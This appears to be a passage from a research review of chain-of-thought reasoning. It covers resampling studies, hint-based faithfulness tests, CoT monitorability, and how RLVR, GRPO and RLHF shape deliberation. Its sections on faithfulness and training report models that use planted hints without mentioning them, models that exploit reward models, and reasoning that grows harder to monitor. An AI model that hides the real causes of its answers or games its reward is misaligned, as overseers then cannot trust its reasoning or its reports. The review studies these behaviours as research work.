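In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models typically switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer suddenly, often in a single step. The steps after this switch don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at the switch shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

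The two findings are compatible. Scalena and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured each answer at the end of a step, which is closer to forcing an answer than to resampling. That preference can jump when the model completes a calculation, even if earlier sentences had already made the result likely.

### Predicting importance from activations

If researchers can tell from a model's activations which sentences matter, they could avoid most of the resampling. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) reported that small probes trained on activations can identify important sentences. The abstract calls their accuracy "reliable" but gives no figure. A figure would also need a baseline, since always guessing "unimportant" could score well.

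According to the abstract, successful probes also suggest that importance is a genuine property of the model's computation. Decoding alone doesn't show this, because a probe for importance might just recognise the type of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple probe could distinguish plans from calculations fairly well, and plans are more important on average.

Two other studies make it less likely that this explanation is complete. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) count a step as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. They found that activations predict importance better than the text does, even before the model has written the later steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by how much it changes the expected reward,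 and finds that consequential steps are relatively rare. Models trained to identify these steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect answers but poorly on correct ones. The activations therefore seem to contain information about importance that a reader of the text would miss, though these results don't show that the model uses it.

### The cost of resampling and what it misses

An average chain in the *Thought Anchors* study has 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts at each sentence makes 14,400 rollouts. If each continuation were half as long as the chain, the model would write about 30 million tokens to analyse a chain of 4,208 tokens. Even with 100 rollouts on each side of a comparison, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance when the answer occurs about half the time. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than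 for monitoring a model as it works.

A study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants reduced the amount of resampling needed. It generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a tiny effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already settled it.

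Running more rollouts would not show what the model computes while it writes a sentence. The model produces the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal over many forward passes, and it could have settled on that method during the first of them or earlier. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) assumes that a model predicts its next step before writing it. Resampling can't test that assumption. It also can't separate the effect of a sentence's words from the effect of other information that the network computes while processing them, because replacing the sentence changes both.

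If replacing a sentence changes the answer, the evidence reaches the second rung of the ladder. To reach the third, researchers could change a written result and predict the new answer. For example, replacing 419,430 with 600,000 should change the answer from 19 bits to 20, since 600,000 is between 2^19 and 2^20. But the model would not write 600,000 after those additions, so the edit is off-policy. If the answer stays at 19, the model may not have used the written number, or it may have detected the error and corrected it.

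## Does the chain of thought report the causes of the answer?

A sentence in a chain of thought can change the answer without telling a reader why the model gave it. In the resampling experiments, a professor's remark gradually biased a model towards a wrong answer through chains that never mentioned the professor. Anyone who wants to use a chain as an explanation has three things to check:

- Validity: do the written steps support the answer?
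- Dependence: would the answer change if the steps did?
- Faithfulness: does the text state the causes that in fact produced the answer?

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6 and includes a note that the answer is 102, which is correct. In this invented example, the note leads the model to answer 102 every time, but with different chains:

| Chain of thought | What happens without the chain | Valid? | Dependence? | Names the note? |
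|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, and 60 + 42 = 102." | The model still answers 102 | Yes | No | No |
| "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 52, and 60 + 52 = 102." | The model answers 96 | No | Yes | No |
| "The note says 102, and notes are always right." | The model still answers 102 | No | No | Yes |

A reader can check validity from the text alone. Researchers can test dependence only by changing the chain and running the model again, and they can test whether the note was a cause only by running the model without the note.

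*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a case in which a sound derivation left out a cause of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem. When the prompt hinted at the correct answer, B, the model wrote a derivation of B with no visible flaw and never mentioned the hint.

Even validity can be hard to judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. In one analysis, the model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. All three graders accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character. The graders had the reference answers, but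 their majority verdict on this model's analyses matched the human label only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause that they know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
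3. Keep the case only if the model switches from another answer to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers with an acknowledgement / all switched answers

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 of 500 questions and acknowledges the hint in 70 of those cases, its acknowledgement rate is 70%, not 14%. The other 400 cases don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the answer, so a model that rarely follows hints leaves few cases to score. Some switches may also be accidental, since any change to a prompt can tip a borderline answer. In those cases, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be accurate, but the test still counts it as unfaithful.

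In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often models that used a hint to reach an answer mentioned it in their chain of thought. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings fewer than 2% of their chains mentioned using the hints.

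Young tested 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, with six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint. As a second measure, Young accepted any chain that contained a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three AI judges. These are the faithfulness rates for five of the models and overall:

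| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two measures differ by 31 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, probably because a model's output can mention the professor and then present the same answer as independently reached. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor may not.

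These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are poor evidence that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Rates also varied with the kind of hint: as classified by Claude, models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 36% of the time.

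Users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint, which about 88% of chains but only 29% of final answers mentioned in a rough keyword count. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are short summaries that leave out most of the chain.

### Rewarding only the answer

A hint test can't show whether a model needed its chain of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They studied models during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer, regardless of the chain. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, as well as Llama 3.2 3B. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from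 ReasoningGym, a collection that includes puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures dependence. The researchers cut the chain after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare its confidence in its final answer with its confidence after the whole chain:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose p_k is 0.25 in the first half of the chain and 0.90 in the second. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.24 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.12.

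Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider can follow the chain to an answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, receives the chain with its answer deleted and works out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. SR doesn't quite measure validity, since a clear chain containing a mistake could lead to the same wrong answer both times.

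Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues conclude from CIR values near zero that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the chain. Low CIR alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because if the jump from 0.25 to 0.90 came a tenth of the way through, CIR would be only 0.024 even though the opening steps had decided the answer. Their conclusion is more convincing given a further experiment, in which they trained separate models to answer without a chain. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those trained to reason, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. Where either measure was high, training with a chain gave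 an advantage of 18 points.

Two remedies worked. One was to show the model some good reasoning before RLVR. The researchers took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and trained the model to imitate chains written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without training it on the final answers. These are approximate values at the end of the RLVR that followed:

| Example chains | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
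| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with larger sets of them.

The other remedy needs no examples. The researchers added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = score for the answer + CIR (or SR)

Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could game the SR reward by copying the question into its chain, but SR still rose when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. Gaming is harder to rule out for CIR, because a model can raise it by becoming less willing to commit to an answer early. But the chains also contained more task-specific intermediate steps, which suggests that this does not explain all of the gains.

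All of these models are small, and none had been trained with RLVR before. Anthropic's earlier result on a larger model, Claude, was somewhat different. Training it on hard mathematics and coding problems at first made it acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Neither study supports assuming that rewarding correct answers is enough to make the chain of thought explain them.

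### Computation or rationalisation?

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. It challenges this assumption because the written reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought can be useful without being a complete explanation. The paper examines whether the chain contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad that helps a model with long sequences of steps, and considers faithfulness in every situation a very demanding standard.

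The reply relies on a distinction that Li and colleagues credit to Emmons and colleagues. A chain is rationalisation if it justifies an answer that the model reached in some other way, and computation if it contains steps that the model needs to reach the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies the distinction to safety. If a harmful action requires written reasoning, the incriminating steps have to appear in the chain, where a monitor can look for them. Monitorability is whether a monitor can use the chain to detect dangerous actions, which is different from whether the chain is faithful.

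Some evidence suggests that models write out more of their reasoning when the problem is harder. In *Unspoken Hints*, models often used a hint without mentioning it when it gave the answer, but frequently referred to it when it was an equation they had to work out. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow only five or six linked steps without a chain of thought. That limit comes from one benchmark and will probably rise, but it suggests that silent reasoning can't yet replace a long written calculation. Anthropic acknowledged that its hint tests used questions too easy to require a chain of thought, so low scores on them don't show what happens when the model needs one.

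But a model can easily use a hint without writing about it, even when the rest of the task is hard. It might need the text to plan a long series of actions and still choose its goal without writing down why. The argument from difficulty is therefore a stronger reason to look in the chain of thought for the steps of a long calculation or plan than for a bias or motive that takes a single step.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a different objection to the hint test. They argue that a chain is a compressed account of a distributed computation, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To find out whether such chains are mere rationalisation, they separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text:

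direct effect = P(hinted prompt, old chain) − P(plain prompt, old chain)

indirect effect = P(plain prompt, new chain) − P(plain prompt, old chain)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has the plain prompt and the chain of thought it wrote for that prompt. If adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the same chain raises the probability to 0.35, the hint's direct effect is 0.25. If keeping the plain prompt but swapping in a chain that was written for the hinted prompt but doesn't mention the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30.

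When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and was often similar in size to the direct effect. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which looks more like rationalisation. Only 36% of the acknowledgements that the AI judge reported were real, and it found just 31% of the real ones, so some chains judged not to mention the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings did not change.

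They also sampled many chains per question and measured the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% at k = 16. The chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows, though they take its steady rise as evidence of incompleteness. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. The model could therefore omit the hint from most of its chains and still reach nearly 90%.

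The indirect effects are good evidence that the answer depends on the chain of thought in at least some cases where the chain doesn't mention the professor. But a reader of those chains still wouldn't learn about the professor. That omission matters to someone checking if an outside opinion swayed the model, whether researchers call the chain unfaithful or incomplete.

An answer can depend more on an unfaithful chain of thought than on a faithful one. Angdembay and colleagues used a benchmark in which people had labelled chains as faithful or unfaithful, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed when one step was missing. Among correct answers, the average change was 0.23 for chains labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled as after-the-fact justifications. The researchers suggest that a model that has solved a problem can derive the answer again without the missing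 step, while a rationalisation depends more on its wording. However, the labels are human judgements, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness to check them against.

The case for monitoring also assumes that a model can't easily disguise the reasoning it has to write down. In 2026 work on a test called CoT-Control, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

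## How do reward and human feedback produce deliberate reasoning?

Most reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards only a correct final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train a model that had only learned to predict text.

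### Comparing attempts at the same question

Their algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage that compares its reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong attempt an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

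GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. But over many questions, habits that occur more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones become more common. A model can therefore learn to check its work without being rewarded for the checks themselves, if checking improves its answers. GRPO also gives a chain of thought the same credit whether or not it affected the answer, which may help explain why Yu and colleagues found that chains of thought became less important on some tasks as accuracy rose.

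If all four attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them, so the model has to succeed occasionally before training can help. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models (trained only to predict text) eight attempts at each of 500 mathematics questions. They concluded that all six succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

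### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

After text prediction, the usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

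The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer throughout training, and it eventually used hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem.

The longer version of Guo and colleagues' report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), counts words that may signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". Their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one solution, the model squared both sides of an equation, rearranged it, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started the problem again. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had developed new ways of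 reasoning by itself, but the published excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped.

A higher limit on response length may also partly explain the timing of the spikes in "wait". At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The list of reflective words also includes "but" and "however", which tend to appear more often in longer text.

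Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning, such as "Aha!" in one solution and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in another. It may have picked them up from its training text, which according to *DeepSeek-R1* contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning then made reflection more frequent.

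R1-Zero's responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. As with backtracking in Huginn, we can't tell from this comparison whether reflection helps, because a model may reflect more on questions that are harder for it.

Liu and colleagues also question the growth in length. The version of GRPO they analyse divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

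When the researchers stopped dividing by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers no longer got steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so it is unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length this bias explains. In any case, a longer chain of thought is weak evidence of more deliberation.

### Skills first, planning links later

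*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews several studies that split RLVR into two stages. Outputs first get shorter as the model quickly becomes reliable at individual skills. They then get longer as it slowly learns to link those skills into a plan. In the binary-digits problem, converting one digit is a skill, and deciding to check the total by converting the whole number to decimal is a planning link. On this account, the "aha moment" comes when the model learns to use the words that make such links.

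A theoretical study in the same review explains the delay. Early in training, the model mostly samples tokens that it already gives a high probability, and the good ones among them quickly become more likely. A better but rarer choice can't be reinforced until the model happens to sample it. For example, if a model proposes a useful check in one attempt out of 1,000, only about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts will include that check.

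The account fits the finding that planning sentences influence the answer more than calculations do. But R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily, and Guo and colleagues report no initial shortening, so at least that part of the pattern may depend on the model or the training setup.

Gandhi and colleagues, whose work Hu and colleagues summarise, examined which habits a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve it. They identified four, shown here with the train-booking agent:

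- **Verification:** it checks the date on the payment page.
- **Backtracking:** it returns to the search page when the date is wrong.
- **Setting subgoals:** it first finds the trains that arrive before noon, then compares their prices.
- **Backward chaining:** it starts from the noon deadline and works out the latest possible departure.

Base models that already showed these habits improved with reinforcement learning and made good use of longer reasoning, while models without them gained little from the same training. Hu and colleagues describe the link as causal. We would expect such a link with GRPO, because the algorithm can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes. The link may also help explain why most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, which Liu and colleagues found did best when given eight attempts at a question.

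Hu and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which reflection mostly confirmed a model's first answer and rarely changed it. Yet training on reasoning chains that contained reflection made the model's first answers more accurate. If this holds generally, some of the benefit of training on deliberation is that the model gets more answers right without revising them.

### Does reward create ability or select it?

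Since GRPO reinforces what a model already does occasionally, researchers disagree about whether it adds any ability. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a question in 5% of attempts, its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Suppose a base model has this 5% chance on every question in a test, while the trained model always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 80% with either one attempt or 100, while the base model's score rises from 5% to about 99.4%. In this invented case, training has made the model much more useful but has also reduced the range of questions it can solve.

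Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. They concluded that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning ability but makes it more likely to use abilities it already has. Hu and colleagues cite later studies that support this view, in which SFT widened the range of solutions a model explored and reinforcement learning narrowed it. One study attributed RLVR's gains to this loss of variety, which would limit how large the gains can be.

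Pass@k also counts lucky answers. Random guessing on questions with four options would give a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. So when a base model catches up at large k, the result is evidence about its reasoning only if the answers are hard to guess or someone has checked the steps.

A different Liu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning could produce solutions absent from the base model. But whether a solution appears absent depends on how many times researchers sample the base model. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will find the solution in about one attempt in a million (0.5^20), so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems makes each choice 95% reliable, the success rate rises to about 36% (0.95^20). The base model could already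 make each choice, but it would almost never have solved the whole problem. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar reconciliation, based on artificial reasoning tasks that let researchers control exactly what the model had learned. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve new kinds of problem when SFT had first taught the basic skills separately, but it generalised as poorly as in the more pessimistic studies when SFT had taught complete solutions instead. After reinforcement learning, the remaining mistakes were increasingly failures of a single basic skill, which suggests that the model had learned to combine the skills.

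This plausibly explains why the studies disagree. It is harder to apply to commercial models, because their training text contains both separate skills and complete solutions to a great many problems, and nobody can say which combinations of skills are new to them.

SFT can also make models worse at problems unlike the training examples, as it did in several studies that Hu and colleagues review. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered part of the loss, but it couldn't fully restore a model that had overfitted to the examples.

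### Learning to turn back

Solutions written for people usually leave out failed attempts, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at recovering from mistakes. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that this lack of practice can make a very large difference in a simple setting.

They represent reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. The path starts at a source and reaches a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch contains K "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by L parallel edges. The model is a table of probabilities for the next move given only the current one. It has no information about the target or earlier moves. Before further training, it chooses at random among the edges at each point, including the one it has just used.

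SFT on the shortest paths teaches this model always to go forward, but those paths contain no backward moves, so it still chooses at random on the way back from a dead end. To get back through a diamond, it must first take one of the L edges across it rather than turn round, then take the single edge that leads further back. If L is 5, the chance of making both choices correctly is 5/6 × 1/6, or 5/36. After a mistake, the model runs forward to the dead end and has to start again. With three diamonds, it gets back to the fork without a mistake about once in 373 tries.

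With RLVR, the model learns to keep backtracking once it has started, and it reaches the target in a time proportional to W × K. In an experiment with 15 branches (W), 15 diamonds per branch (K) and 5 edges per diamond (L), it took about 900 moves on average. For the SFT model, Wei and Kim give a time proportional to W × L^K, where L^K alone is about 30 billion for the same values. The odds of 5/36 per diamond imply even faster growth, by a factor of 7.2 per diamond rather than 5, which strengthens their conclusion.

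The advantage comes from the paths used in training. In Wei and Kim's analysis, a model trained by SFT on the RLVR model's paths, which include dead ends and returns, also learned to backtrack efficiently. A separate search program can also help by preventing the model from repeating a move, which reduces the time for SFT on shortest paths to W × K × L. An agent's harness could do something similar by listing what the agent has already tried.

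The result depends on a penalty for length. In the proof, every attempt continues until it reaches the target, so all attempts earn the same reward for success and differ only in their length penalty. R1-Zero had a limit on length but no length penalty in its reward. Wei and Kim expect the limit to have a similar effect, though they do not prove it.

Their model also doesn't deliberate in the sense used here, because it keeps no intermediate result and follows a fixed rule for each move. The graph shows when it has reached a dead end, but a reasoning model has to work out for itself that an approach has failed. The theorem doesn't explain how a reasoning model learns to do that.

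### What human feedback adds

A program can't check whether a holiday plan is appealing or an explanation is clear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

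If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a single-step decision, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score. The paper contrasts this with multi-step training, where an agent acts, sees the result and can earn rewards for partial progress, and it associates planning with multi-step training. But a single score doesn't prevent deliberation from developing, since R1-Zero developed it with only one reward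 per response.

What the model is rewarded for seems more important. On a hard mathematics problem, it usually has to get several intermediate results right to earn any reward. Human raters can prefer a response for its tone or layout, and if they see only the final text, they can't tell whether the model revised a plan along the way. They can also reward careful reasoning if they notice it and the task needs it.

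Human labels on individual reasoning steps address deliberation more directly. An annotator marks each step as right or wrong, and developers train a reward model to predict the marks. This could show where the reasoning failed, whereas GRPO spreads one reward over the whole attempt. But a good chain of thought may include a mistake the model later corrects. In the binary-digits problem, an annotator would mark the first answer of 20 as wrong, although working it out gave the model something to check. Guo and colleagues raise a similar problem with predicting the final reward from part of a long chain, since the model may later contradict what it has written. They used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks, for either answers or steps, because they had seen language models exploit them.

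People influenced the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built after R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model used the rewritten chains as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column below, uses another language model to judge which responses are preferable.

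| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of rewritten chains | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | RLVR, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RLVR, with preference rewards at the end | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Because of the rewriting, R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices and may make users trust the model too much. The model from Dev1, the first stage to use the rewritten chains, also scored well below R1-Zero on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples.

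DeepSeek introduced preference rewards late in R1's training, using them in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that rule-based rewards first had to establish the model's reasoning, which was still fragile. With longer training on preference rewards, the model could exploit the reward model. In one run, its helpfulness reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

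Even this stage is weak evidence about human feedback, because DeepSeek-V3, another language model, made the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward. The reward also applied only to the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Scores rose by 25 percentage points on AlpacaEval and by less than 2 on AIME in the final stage, but the stage also included rule-based rewards, so we can't attribute either change to preferences alone.

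The evidence that human feedback produces deliberation is therefore much weaker than the evidence for RLVR. R1-Zero can be compared directly with the same model before it was trained on rewards that a program could check. R1's final stage offers no comparable test for human preferences, and the experiments that found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku studied only the finished model, so they can't show whether human feedback produced that planning. Researchers could test whether RLHF alters planning by repeating the rhyme swaps on a model before and after preference training, with no other change. If the trained version represented its planned word earlier, or prepared more of the line for it, that would be direct evidence of an effect.

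## What changes inside the network when it learns to deliberate?

Researchers have also compared networks before and after they learned to reason, because counting correct answers can't fully settle whether reward creates new abilities or selects ones the model already had. The main hypothesis is that a base model already has the skills needed for deliberate reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking, and that training teaches it when to use them. On this view, the model behind the train-booking agent could compare a date with the request before training, and training just taught it to make that comparison when it reaches the payment page.

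To support the hypothesis, researchers must find a part of the base model and show that the trained model uses that part, rather than a new one with the same function.

### A backtracking direction in a base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a part in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared this base model with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation (here, SFT on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1).

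The reasoning model wrote 300 chains, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers ran the chains through both models and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They computed one vector from each model:

steering vector = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation overall

The base model's vector came from the model before distillation changed its weights. Yet adding it to layer 10 of the reasoning model made that model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as with the vector from its own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The base model's vector did not work by directly raising the score of words like "wait". Several control vectors had much less effect, although random noise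 also made "wait" somewhat more common.

Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two models therefore seem to share a representation, but it leads to backtracking only in the reasoning model. This does not show that the base model can already backtrack. The result may also differ for other base models, since DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was active across much of the text, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They regard their result as proof that such representations can exist in a base model, not as a full account of reasoning.

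### Steering a base model at the right moments

A stronger test is whether well-timed steering can make a base model reason like its trained counterpart. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a paper published at ICML 2026, tried this on nine pairs of models. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the kinds of reasoning step.** They averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence, then used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories.
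2. **Learn a vector for each category.** They fed the trained model's text to the base model and found the tokens where the two models made different predictions. They then adjusted the vectors until adding them pushed the base model towards the trained model's choice.
3. **Generate text with a hybrid.** Both models read the text so far. If they predict the same token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the trained model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

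The score is the share of the trained model's improvement that the hybrid achieves:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

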